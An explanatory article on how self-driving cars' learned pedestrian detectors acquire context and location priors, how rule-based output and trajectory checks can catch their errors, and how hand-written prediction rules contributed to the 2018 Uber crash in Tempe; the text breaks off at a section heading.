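# Prior Knowledge in Self-Driving Perception: Why Learned Detectors Lack Built-In Road Rules, and How Rule-Based Layers Check Them

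## How a self-driving car turns sensor data into objects, and where a rule can be added

A self-driving car uses a chain of programs to turn sensor data into steering, acceleration and braking. One of these programs, the perception system, turns the data into a list of objects, each with a class (pedestrian, car, traffic light), a position and a speed. Most perception systems rely on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The weights come from training on examples, and engineers don't write the rules of the road into them. If engineers want the car to respect a fact that every driver knows, such as that one traffic lamp is not red and green at once, they have to add it somewhere in the chain, and the mistakes it can catch depend on where they add it.

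### One pedestrian, from the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h. Cameras record her colour and shape, but a single image doesn't directly measure distance. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it directly measures how fast an object is approaching. Pedestrian detectors mainly use camera images because these hold much richer features than lidar or radar data, according to *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022). Some also use lidar for depth.

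*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) gives the conventional order of the stages that follow as localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. Localisation finds the car's position, often using a detailed map of the lanes.

Perception starts with a learned detector, a neural network trained on labelled examples to find and classify objects in sensor data. It puts a box around the woman and labels her "pedestrian". A single box has no speed, so a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one object with a history. The tracker also keeps track of the object when the detector briefly misses it, and designers choose how long it does so. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a scenario with a stopped car ahead as its test case. In that scenario, the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive missed detections, and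 five further misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, for example, those fourteen frames pass in less than a second and a half.

Prediction extends the woman's track into the next few seconds, often with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements. Wörmann and colleagues point out that such filters work well over short spans but degrade over longer ones because they don't take the surroundings into account. The filter predicts that she will continue straight across the road, even if there is a traffic island where she might stop.

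Planning comes next, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides it into path planning (the route to the destination), behaviour planning (whether to yield, follow or overtake) and motion planning (the exact movement). The result is a trajectory, which gives the car's planned position at every moment of the near future. Control software converts this into steering and brake commands.

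All of this has to happen quickly. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) calculate that an automatic emergency brake needs 22 metres to stop a car travelling at 30 km/h, assuming poor grip, 0.4 seconds of processing and a few metres of allowance. The car in the example therefore has 18 metres, or a little over two seconds, in which to detect the woman.

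### Training, boxes and scores

Developers train a detector on a large set of images in which people have drawn a box around every object of interest and labeled its class. The network takes an image and outputs its own boxes. A formula called the loss measures the difference between those boxes and the human-drawn ones as a single number. An algorithm then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and makes those small adjustments. The process repeats with the next images.

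Feifel and colleagues trained 44 pedestrian detectors like this on CityPersons, a collection of labelled street scenes, with up to 50,000 steps per detector and eight images per step. The main part of each network had already learned to classify ordinary photographs. The loss had three terms, for the centre of the box, its size and a small correction to its position, and none of them concerned kerbs, crosswalks or signals.

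For each object, a trained detector outputs a box, a class and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* describes the score as a measure of how likely the class is to be right. The measure is rough, so Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, fit a second model on 21,831 labelled driving images to get usable probabilities from one popular detector.

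The raw output also tends to contain several overlapping boxes for the same person. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it too much. This is already a small hand-written rule, based on the assumption that two people seldom fill the same patch of an image. In a crowd, it can delete the box of a real pedestrian who stands half behind another.

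### Missed detections and false alarms

Developers must also set a score threshold below which the system discards a box. Researchers test a threshold by comparing the remaining boxes with the human-labeled ones. They commonly count two boxes as a match if the area they share is more than half of the total area they cover. A missed detection (a false negative) is a real object that the perception system does not report. A false alarm (a false positive, or "ghost") is a reported object that does not exist. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections.

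Taylor and colleagues measured this tradeoff between missed objects and false alarms. They took YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, without changing its weights, and allowed it to miss up to 20% of objects. On the driving dataset BDD100K, with a threshold chosen on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Separate, lower thresholds for the night images brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for. The detector was trained on general photographs rather than driving scenes, and the false alarms were counted on single images without a tracker. A production system should therefore do much better, though it would still face the same tradeoff.

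The threshold for keeping a box depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let λ be the number of false alarms that a designer would accept to avoid one missed object, and let p be the probability that a given box contains a real object. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of λ, the expected loss is 1 − p for keeping the box and λp for dropping it. Keeping the box is at least as good as dropping it when λp ≥ 1 − p, which is equivalent to p ≥ 1/(1 + λ). The threshold is therefore 50% for a designer who considers both errors equally bad, and 1% for one who would accept 99 false alarms to avoid a miss. Taylor and colleagues propose letting the user set λ.

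Lowering the confidence threshold cannot recover an object if the network produces no box for it. Feifel and colleagues tested 44 detectors on the 348 clearly visible pedestrians in their test images who stood within the braking distance of about 22 metres. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.01, which lets nearly every box through, seven detectors each missed one pedestrian, a miss rate of 0.29%. That rate is low for a benchmark, but pedestrians this close and visible are the easy cases.

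*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, notes that false alarms, or ghosts, are also dangerous when they make a car brake hard at high speed with another vehicle behind it. The paper adds that the system can detect a real object but misjudge its position or speed, or misread its meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light. At a distance of 150 metres, a position error of 5 metres is less than 3.5% of the distance, but it can determine whether a stopped car appears to be in the lane ahead, which requires immediate braking, or on the side of the road, which does not.

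### Priors, hard constraints and soft constraints

A prior is an estimate of how likely something is before looking at the current sensor data. For example, a pedestrian is more likely to be at a crosswalk than in the middle of a motorway. Bayes' rule combines a prior with evidence: the odds after seeing the data equal the prior odds multiplied by how much more likely the data are if the object is there than if it is not. In an invented example, a dim shape in the camera image is 50 times more likely if a pedestrian is present. At a crosswalk where someone is on the road one moment in 50, the shape makes a pedestrian about 50% probable. Between crosswalks, where someone is on the road one moment in 5,000, the same shape makes a pedestrian only about 1% probable. The prior helps the car detect pedestrians at the crosswalk from weak evidence, but between crosswalks it can lead the car to dismiss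 someone who is really there.

A network can learn priors from its training data, and a designer can also add built-in priors through its structure, loss or inputs. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), a survey of methods for adding knowledge to learning systems, mentions the most common example. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same small filters at every position because its designers knew that an object stays the same wherever it appears. A pedestrian on the left pavement therefore activates the same filters as one on the right.

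Constraints are rules about which outputs are acceptable. No correct output can break a hard constraint. For example, one lamp cannot be red and green at the same time, so if a detector reports both, the output is wrong regardless of what is on the street. A soft constraint usually holds but has exceptions. Pedestrians mostly cross at crosswalks, but a report of one crossing elsewhere may be true, so the rule can justify checking the detection again but not deleting it. Traffic law also contains soft constraints, since a driver may have to cross a solid line to get around an obstacle.

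### Four places for a rule

The earliest point at which a rule can be added is training. Developers can add examples that illustrate the rule, change the structure of the network, or add a term to the loss. In von Rueden and colleagues' version of the last option, the total loss is a weighted sum of the usual label error, a standard penalty on the network's complexity, and a term that grows with each violation of the rule. The network then learns to avoid violations the same way it learns to place boxes, and it does both imperfectly. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) states that loss-based methods cannot guarantee that the outputs obey the rule, although they can help a network learn from less data.

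The other three places are outside the learned network, in what engineers call a verification layer, a second component that tests the main system's output and can flag, correct or override it. An output check tests the perception system's output, and a trajectory check tests the car's planned path.

An output check can correct a detector's labels to obey a rule, but the corrected labels may still be wrong. Suppose a detector gives one lamp a score of 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green, and both scores clear the threshold. A corrector deletes the green label, which guarantees that the output obeys the rule against a lamp being both colors. If the lamp was green, the output is now consistent but wrong, and the correction has removed the contradiction that might have alerted the rest of the system to the error.

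An output check can instead raise an alarm and leave the report unchanged. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment*, a 2026 radar study, is one example.

The method in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) takes the position, size and heading that a network has predicted for a vehicle, computes the radar echoes that such a vehicle should produce, and measures how far the real echoes lie from them. A large distance marks the prediction as suspect, and a later part of the system must decide how to respond, for instance by slowing down. Like many output checks, the method tests only objects that the network has reported, so it can expose a nonexistent or misplaced car but not one that the network missed. To find a missed object, a check needs another source, such as earlier frames or a different sensor.

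The last place to add a rule is the planned path. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes how researchers translate traffic law into formulas that a computer can test against a trajectory. One such formula might require the car to stop before the intersection if the light is red. A planner can treat a rule such as a minimum following distance as a strict limit, or add a penalty for breaking it if the rule allows exceptions. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reviews other monitors that compare the path with the predicted movements of nearby road users and hand control to a fallback system if the two conflict.

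Output checks and trajectory checks catch different errors. If the perception system reports the woman on the road correctly but the planner draws a path through her, a trajectory check rejects the path, while an output check finds nothing wrong. If the perception system misses her, a trajectory check that uses the same list of objects finds no conflict and approves the path. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) concludes that once a sound safety model governs the driving decisions, and its assumptions hold, only sensing failures can still lead to an incident. Some sensing failures are harmless, such as missing an object 50 metres off the side of the road that would not have changed what the car should do. A trajectory check with its own sensors can catch some of the objects the main system misses, unless one cause, such as darkness in front of two cameras, makes both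 fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Everything so far assumes a modular system, with separate programs for perception, prediction and planning. Engineers can debug and replace each program on its own, and a rule can act on the object list that passes between them. But the interfaces are brittle, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), and a team may improve its detector on measures that have little to do with good planning. An end-to-end system is one network that turns sensor data into a driving path or controls, and training adjusts weights throughout the network to reduce errors in the final driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, as a turning point because a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. If such a network produces no object list, a rule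 can't check the objects and can be added only through training or a check on the path. Many systems called end-to-end still keep some internal structure, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design, with explicit objects alongside learned features and a separate check on the trajectory.

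## What a trained detector knows about crosswalks

A typical pedestrian detector may learn to associate people with crosswalks, because its training images show many people there and few in the middle of fast roads. Its code contains no rule that people are more likely to be on the road at a crosswalk than between crosswalks. Its developers don't choose how strong the learned association is, and the usual accuracy tests don't reveal it, because the test images follow the same patterns as the training images.

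### Convolutions, transformers and position

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in the image, so it has no separate weights for the places where people tend to cross. Such weights wouldn't capture the link between crosswalks and pedestrians anyway, because a crosswalk can appear near the bottom of one image and halfway up the next, depending on its distance. To represent that link, the network must combine features of the painted stripes with features of the person standing on them. Its structure allows this because each layer draws on a patch of the layer below. After many layers, the features behind one box depend on a larger part of the image than the box covers, as Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos point out in *The Elephant in the Room* (2018). The stripes can therefore change the score of a pedestrian standing on them, but the design doesn't guarantee that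 they will.

Transformers, the other common design, have even less prior knowledge built in. A transformer cuts the image into patches and computes, for every pair, how much the content of one should feed into the description of the other. It learns during training how these weights depend on the content. A pure vision transformer must even learn from data that neighbouring patches tend to belong to the same object, which a convolutional network gets from its structure. But a transformer can link a figure to stripes on the far side of the image in one step, so it can easily learn the crosswalk fact if the training images contain it. Many detectors put a transformer after a set of convolutional layers.

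*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) separates weaknesses in a network's nature, such as the lack of causal reasoning, from weaknesses in its nurture, such as biased or insufficient data. Better data can often fix weaknesses in nurture. Crosswalk knowledge involves both nature and nurture, because it isn't built into the network's structure and the network learns it only as strongly as it happens to appear in the training images. Pavlitska et al. also list a lack of plausibility among the main weaknesses of these networks, which can report a pedestrian floating in mid-air with high confidence.

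### A loss that scores boxes one at a time

Training doesn't ask for the crosswalk fact either. Wörmann and colleagues describe two families of detectors. One-stage detectors generally divide the image into a grid and predict a class probability and a box for each cell. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region. In both families the loss usually scores every cell or region separately and adds up the results. For a single class, a common choice is binary cross-entropy:

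−[t ln s + (1 − t) ln(1 − s)]

Here t is 1 if a pedestrian is present and 0 if not, and s is the network's score between 0 and 1. A pedestrian with a score of 0.02 adds −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the total, whether she stands on a crosswalk or a motorway. No term in the sum relates pedestrians to crosswalks. Often such a term couldn't be added, because the labels don't include crosswalks. For example, COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that many researchers use to train and test detectors, labels 80 kinds of object but not crosswalks.

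The network learns the fact anyway by minimizing the same formula. Suppose it cannot tell a group of training regions apart, and a share q of them contain a pedestrian. If it gives each region the score s, the average loss is −[q ln s + (1 − q) ln(1 − s)]. The derivative with respect to s is zero at s = q, so the best score equals that share. A network that detects the stripes can separate dim shapes on a crosswalk from dim shapes on bare asphalt, and it then minimizes its loss by giving the two groups different scores.

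A well-trained detector therefore does contain the crosswalk prior of its training set. If developers collected their images in a city centre, the prior fits the city centre. Real detectors follow the formula only roughly, partly because some use modified losses that give hard examples extra weight. Rare cases also have little influence on training. If one pedestrian in 1,000 walks between crosswalks at night and the network gives each of them a score of 0.02, they add only about 0.004 to the average loss per pedestrian.

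### Maps that the detector never receives

Many self-driving cars use a detailed map with every crosswalk marked on it to find their position and plan their route, but the detector often receives only sensor data. Buehler (2023), in *Technically Speaking*, describes the system at Motional, a robotaxi developer, where two detectors run in parallel, one on lidar, radar and camera data and the other on camera images alone. A tracker links their detections over time. Another network then uses image crops of each tracked object from several frames to determine finer details, such as whether a pedestrian near a crosswalk is looking to cross or just talking to a friend.

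Context helps Motional's cars infer what a pedestrian intends. But the later network works on objects the detectors have already found, so it can't recover a person both detectors missed.

The survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes several ways researchers have tried giving the map to the detector itself. Designers can stack an overhead image of the map on an overhead image of the lidar points, or process the map and the lidar data in separate networks and merge the resulting features. A cruder method deletes every detection outside the relevant part of the map. The survey calls the choice among such methods an open challenge.

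HDNET, a lidar detector from 2018, is an early example of the stacking method. According to Wörmann and colleagues, it takes a mask of the road surface as an additional input. During training, its designers withheld the map at random so that the detector would also work where no map exists. The road mask can help the detector locate vehicles, but it doesn't distinguish a crosswalk from the asphalt on either side.

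The precaution had a practical reason. In the same year, *Real-time Dynamic Object Detection for Autonomous Driving using Prior 3D-Maps* (2018) noted that high-definition maps still did not cover most areas. Even a complete map goes out of date when road works move a crossing, and a detector that depends on the map may then do worse than one that never had it. Work on such inputs continues, for instance in *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (2026).

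### Hand-built geometry, and why designers turned to data

Older vision systems did contain written knowledge about scenes. In *Putting Objects in Perspective* (2006), Derek Hoiem, Alexei Efros and Martial Hebert combined an ordinary car and pedestrian detector with estimates of the horizon, the camera's height and the surfaces in the image. Their central relation is that, on flat ground with a roughly level camera, an object's real height is about the camera's height multiplied by the object's height in the image, divided by the distance in the image from the object's base to the horizon.

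Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and the base of a box is 100 pixels below the horizon. If the box is 110 pixels tall, the object is about 1.65 metres tall and may well be a person. A 300-pixel box at the same place would mean a person 4.5 metres tall, so the system lowers the box's score. Several confident detections of cars and people also help the system locate the horizon.

Rosenfeld and colleagues observed in 2018 that detectors seldom represented relations between kinds of objects and their layout, although this had been popular in earlier work. Many researchers said their methods used context, but those methods did so by mixing information from the whole image into the features used for each decision.

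The change came partly because hand-written geometry depends on assumptions such as flat ground, which fail when a person stands at the top of a steep street. Data also brought larger gains. Wörmann and colleagues report that when Hasan and colleagues tested pedestrian detectors on datasets other than those they were trained on, a well-trained general-purpose detector beat specialised ones. The advantage came from large collections of web and surveillance images with more people, poses and partly hidden bodies. When rare objects cause trouble, developers now often respond with more data. Buehler writes that Motional shows its network under-represented classes such as fire trucks more often during training, then looks for image crops about which the network is uncertain and has people label them. The preference isn't universal, since Mobileye defends fixed abstractions that its engineers define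 and Waymo still equips its cars with detailed maps.

### Early experiments on learned context

A network that learns context from data may rely on it too heavily. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a commercial image-tagging service that correctly labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence but failed to find cows on a beach.

For a controlled test, Beery and her co-authors used camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when an animal passes. Each camera has its own unchanging background. They trained networks on 13,553 images from ten locations, then tested them on other images from those locations and on images from nine new ones. The animals and the region stayed the same. When naming the animal in a whole image, a network had an error rate of 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Cropping the image to the animal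 reduced these rates to 8% and 20%, but the error still more than doubled at new locations. Using all the training images instead of a quarter of them only raised the share of cropped animals named correctly at new locations from 80.6% to 83.4%.

Accuracy at new locations dropped much less for finding the animals than for naming them. On single frames, the detectors' average precision, which summarizes missed objects and false alarms on a scale up to 100, fell from about 77 at familiar locations to about 71 at new ones. The difference nearly vanished when the researchers took the most confident detection from each short sequence of frames. This matters for driving because a car has to notice that something is on the road before it needs to know what it is.

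Rosenfeld and colleagues cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at many positions in a picture of a living room. A leading detector missed the elephant at some positions and labelled it a chair at another. Objects that the elephant didn't touch, such as a cup and some books, disappeared from the results or changed class. They then repeated this with a range of objects in 29 images. The pasted object clearly disturbed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions, and at 4.5% when they counted only positions where it covered none of them. Pasting leaves sharp edges that no camera produces, so unfamiliar context may not account for all of these errors.

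Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, used unaltered photographs. Their training set had 2,209 images of skis with a person and only 29 of skis without one. They trained a network to list the objects in an image, then picked the 20 categories whose recognition depended most on a companion object that often appeared with them. They tested each category with and without its companion. Mean average precision was 66.2 with the companion and 24.5 without. The network learned from lists of objects without boxes, so its training did less than a detector's would to make it rely on the appearance of the skis themselves. The figures also cover only the 20 most companion-dependent of 171 categories.

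Singh and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of giving the rare images ten times the weight in the loss, which raised the score without the companion to 30.4 but lowered the score with it to 60.8. Their own method reserved half of the network's final features for objects seen without their companions, and it scored 28.8 and 66.0. A 2021 replication under the same title again found large gaps when it repeated the experiment on attributes of animals. The remedy did worse there, lowering the score without the usual companion in ten of sixteen pairs of attributes.

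### Recent detectors still depend on context

Detectors have improved greatly since those experiments, and researchers often assumed that larger networks and more data would remove the problem. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested this with a measure of how strongly two kinds of object go together, called normalised pointwise mutual information. If p(a) and p(b) are the shares of images that contain each object and p(a, b) is the share that contain both, the measure is

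ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / −ln p(a, b)

Normalized pointwise mutual information is 1 if two objects always appear together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never appear together. Suppose 20% of street images contain a crosswalk, 30% contain a pedestrian and 12% contain both. If the two were independent, only 6% of images would contain both. The value is therefore ln(0.12/0.06) / −ln 0.12, or about 0.33, a moderate association.

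Gairola and colleagues compared networks' scores for objects in COCO photographs when the other objects present were typical and when they were untypical. Every family of networks with a reported comparison scored lower in untypical company, by 5.4 to 11 percentage points. Larger networks had smaller gaps, but the gaps remained. More training data didn't narrow the gap in the pair they compared. A network trained on 2 billion captioned images had a gap of 11.0 points, while a similar one trained on 400 million had a gap of 9.5.

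They also generated realistic scenes with pairs of objects that never appear together in COCO. People named the main object in 98.3% of scenes that showed it alone and in 97.3% of scenes that included the second object, while one network's accuracy fell from 98% to 67%. Training the network on images with objects pasted into unusual combinations brought its accuracy back to 96 or 97% on the generated scenes. Pasting helped much less on real photographs, where it shrank the gap for that type of network from 5.5 points to 3.7 at best.

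How detectors fail in unfamiliar settings matters for a car. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut single objects out of COCO photographs and placed them on other natural backgrounds. Across five detectors, missed detections rose by 90 to 227%, while false alarms fell by 33 to 61%. The detectors mostly reported nothing where the object stood, rather than a different object. On the least fitting backgrounds, the share of objects for which the network produced any box, however low its score, fell by 22.5%, while the scores of the remaining boxes fell by only about 3%. Lowering the confidence threshold therefore recovers only some of the missed objects.

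Zlotnikov and colleagues checked the result on unaltered photographs, where pasting couldn't have caused it. They sorted objects by how well they matched the type of scene. In the worst-matching fifth, the detectors missed 29 to 66% more objects than in the middle fifth. They also missed 8 to 23% more in the best-matching fifth, which a simple learned prior wouldn't predict. The researchers suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about lighting, size and arrangement in familiar scenes and fail when an object meets only some of them. Crowding might also contribute, since typical scenes can hold many small, overlapping objects.

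Adding about 11,000 altered images to one detector's training set also reduced the number of objects it missed in ordinary photographs by 9 to 21%, depending on the type of alteration.

### Unusual places on the road

Everyday photographs only partly represent driving, where the camera always looks along a road. In Cityscapes, a standard set of driving images, background such as road and sidewalk fills far more pixels than objects, according to *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024). A detector trained on such images has many chances to associate each object with the surface around it.

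In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add strange objects to photographs of real streets. They tested detectors that search for whatever a text prompt describes. With the prompt "object", the strongest detector missed 25 of 179 real obstacles (14%) and 582 of 3,539 generated ones (16%). An object's position affected the result more than what the object was, and certain scenes repeatedly produced misses whatever the generator put there. The detector used a very low threshold to find that many objects, and it gave about ten false alarms per image on the real photographs.

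*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests driving models on pairs of routes in the simulator CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one thing is changed in the second. In one scenario, the change is a small group of pedestrians who walk along the car's own lane and sometimes pause. SimLingo, a driving model that uses a front camera and can describe its actions in words, collided in 87% of these runs. Its score, which combines driving quality with the share of routes completed successfully, fell from 98.5 to 19.7. Its descriptions often mentioned a nonexistent car or cyclist ahead. SimLingo had learned to follow vehicles in a lane, and it apparently treated the people as vehicles.

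In other Fail2Drive scenarios, a learned prior overrode the sensor data. When the researchers turned parked cars to unusual angles, two models often predicted the standard angle from training instead. One model, TransFuser++, failed to put boxes around obstacles that were plainly visible in its lidar data and drove into them.

These scores measure the whole drive, so a low score doesn't always mean that perception failed. The model PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, yet its score fell from perfect to zero when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from a construction site and left the large warning sign in place. CARLA's pedestrians are also computer-generated, and the researchers don't claim their results carry over to real roads.

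There is strong evidence that detectors miss objects in unfamiliar settings. But none of these tests compares real pedestrians at crosswalks with real pedestrians midblock (between crosswalks) at the same distance, lighting and visibility, so they don't measure how much a production detector's miss rate rises for a person crossing midblock.

### The same shape at a crosswalk and midblock

Even a perfectly calibrated prior can lead to a bad decision if the car ignores how serious different mistakes would be. Suppose a detector picks up a faint upright shape that is 20 times more likely to appear when a pedestrian is present than when one is not. At a crosswalk, the prior odds of a pedestrian are 1 to 10. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 10, or a probability of about 67%. Midblock, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, which become 20 to 1,000, or about 2%. A detector that keeps boxes above 50% reports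 the pedestrian at the crosswalk and drops the one midblock, although the image evidence is the same.

If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed pedestrian as a loss of 1,000, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian is at least 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The table gives the expected loss from braking and from not braking, with a motorway added for comparison.

| Place | Prior odds | Probability given the shape | Expected loss if the car ignores it | Expected loss if it brakes |
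|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 1 to 10 | 67% | 667 | 0.33 |
| Midblock | 1 to 1,000 | 2% | 19.6 | 0.98 |
| Motorway | 1 to 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The car should brake at the crosswalk and midblock, but on the motorway this single faint shape isn't enough to justify braking. Braking and ignoring the shape are equally good when the prior odds of a pedestrian are 1 to 20,000, so location changes the decision only where pedestrians are extremely rare.

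The drawback is false alarms. At odds of 1 to 50, the car brakes 50 times for nothing for every real pedestrian midblock, and hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Each response therefore needs its own threshold. Avoiding one miss might justify only 20 false alarms for emergency braking, which puts its threshold at 1/21, or 4.8%, and rules it out for the midblock shape. Easing off the accelerator is much less risky, so a 2% chance can justify it while the car waits for more evidence.

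If a second frame also favours a pedestrian by 20 to 1, independently of the first, the probability of a midblock pedestrian rises to 29%, and a third such frame raises it to 89%. But successive frames are seldom independent. A shadow that looks like a person in one frame will probably look like one in the next, so a tracker that multiplies the odds by 20 each time will overestimate the probability.

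Combining a detector with a map can also count the same prior twice. The calculation treats the factor of 20 as evidence from the image alone, but a trained network's score already includes the prior from its training images, as the cross-entropy formula shows. Suppose the network has taken the location into account and outputs 2% for the midblock shape. If an engineer multiplies those odds of 1 to 50 by the map's prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the result is 1 to 50,000, or 0.002%. That is far below the braking threshold, so the car drives on. To avoid this, the engineer has to know the training prior and divide it out before applying the map's prior.

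### Uses of a location prior

A location prior can safely make a car more careful. Near a crosswalk, it can lower the score needed to keep a faint detection, reduce the approach speed, or raise the predicted chance that someone on the kerb will step out. If the prior is wrong because the crossing is closed or nobody is there, the car loses a little time.

The same prior becomes dangerous when it is used to remove detections. A system that deletes a detection because people rarely stand at that spot is most likely to miss the pedestrians whom other drivers also don't expect. Raising the detection threshold midblock has the same effect but is harder to notice. Engineers can cause the same problem if they lower the threshold at crosswalks and raise it everywhere else to keep the number of false alarms fixed. Assumptions about where people cross can also cause harm after detection. The software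 of the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

There is a reasonable case for deleting some detections. A life-size person on an advertisement can produce a confident detection, and a map may show that the "pedestrian" would have to be inside the wall of a building. That is physically impossible, whereas a person between crosswalks is only uncommon. But such a deletion is only as reliable as the map and the car's estimate of its own position. An error of a metre can make the system place a person inside the wall when they are standing in front of it.

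Designers should not set the prior for a pedestrian to zero anywhere a person can physically reach. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, so a prior of zero stays zero however clear the image becomes. With prior odds of 1 to 100,000, four independent frames like the one in the example raise the probability of a pedestrian above 60%.

Developers can also measure a detector's miss rate separately at crosswalks and elsewhere. Suppose that 95% of the pedestrians in a test set are at crosswalks, and the detector misses 0.5% of them but 10% of the rest. The overall miss rate is just under 1%, which hides the twentyfold difference between the two groups.

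## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a written assumption about crosswalks

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, and it predicted her movements from hand-written rules about how each kind of object behaves. When it finally detected an emergency, another rule delayed braking.

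The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report describes a software rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks. According to the report's timeline, this rule never applied to Herzberg because the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Many news reports nevertheless blamed the crash on the rule.

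### From first detection to impact

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a lidar unit, eight radars, eleven cameras and its own driving software. The car was heading north at about 71 km/h (44 mph) in the right-hand lane, on a dry road with street lights. Herzberg was walking from the median on the car's left towards the kerb on its right. The nearest crosswalk was 116 metres further on.

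The table condenses the NTSB's timeline. The distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds come from the investigators, and the other distances are estimates based on the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 100 m | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still, outside the car's path |
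| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Driving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Several changes between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and driving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Riding along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
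| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 4 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

For the first four seconds, the software predicted that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it labelled her "other", treated her as stationary, and planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking to the right, so the plan would have taken the car towards where she was heading. Three tenths of a second later, there was no longer room to steer around her.

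The car slowed from 44.8 mph to 43.2 mph to prepare for a right turn at the next intersection, not in response to Herzberg.

### How the software predicted paths

ATG's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, which was a list of its earlier positions, and its goal. The goal was a typical destination for that class of object in that place. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to drive along the lane.

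Each time the label changed, the software stopped using this history. It then in effect treated Herzberg as a new object with no known motion, and usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

When a label stayed the same, the software built up a short position history, but it seems to have given more weight to the object's assumed goal. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it had held the label "vehicle" for 0.3 seconds. A person walking at about 1.4 m/s moves only 40 centimetres in that time, so the software had little evidence of sideways movement against the assumption that vehicles drive along their lanes. In the 4.1 seconds between first detection and the "other" label at 1.5 seconds, the same person would walk nearly 6 metres. A system that kept every position through the label changes would have had a clear track across the road. Even a simple rule that flags label changes would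 have been triggered repeatedly.

The software gave "other" objects no goal. Because they were unidentified, it treated their current position as fixed and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. This amounted to predicting that they would stay still. The lanes on North Mill Avenue are about 4.1 metres wide, so a person walking at 1.4 m/s crosses one in about three seconds. A more cautious rule would have allowed for an unknown object in the next lane moving into the car's lane within that time. It would also have caused more false alarms, because the car would have had to slow down for bags and bushes too.

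When the software labelled an object as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, it assigned no explicit goal, so it did not start by assuming that the person might cross the road. It could still predict a midblock crossing from the pedestrian's speed and direction, as long as it kept detecting them and labelling them as a pedestrian. The crosswalk rule was a location prior that affected the predicted path of someone the car had already detected, rather than one that lowered a detector's score, which can hide a real pedestrian.

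### One second without braking

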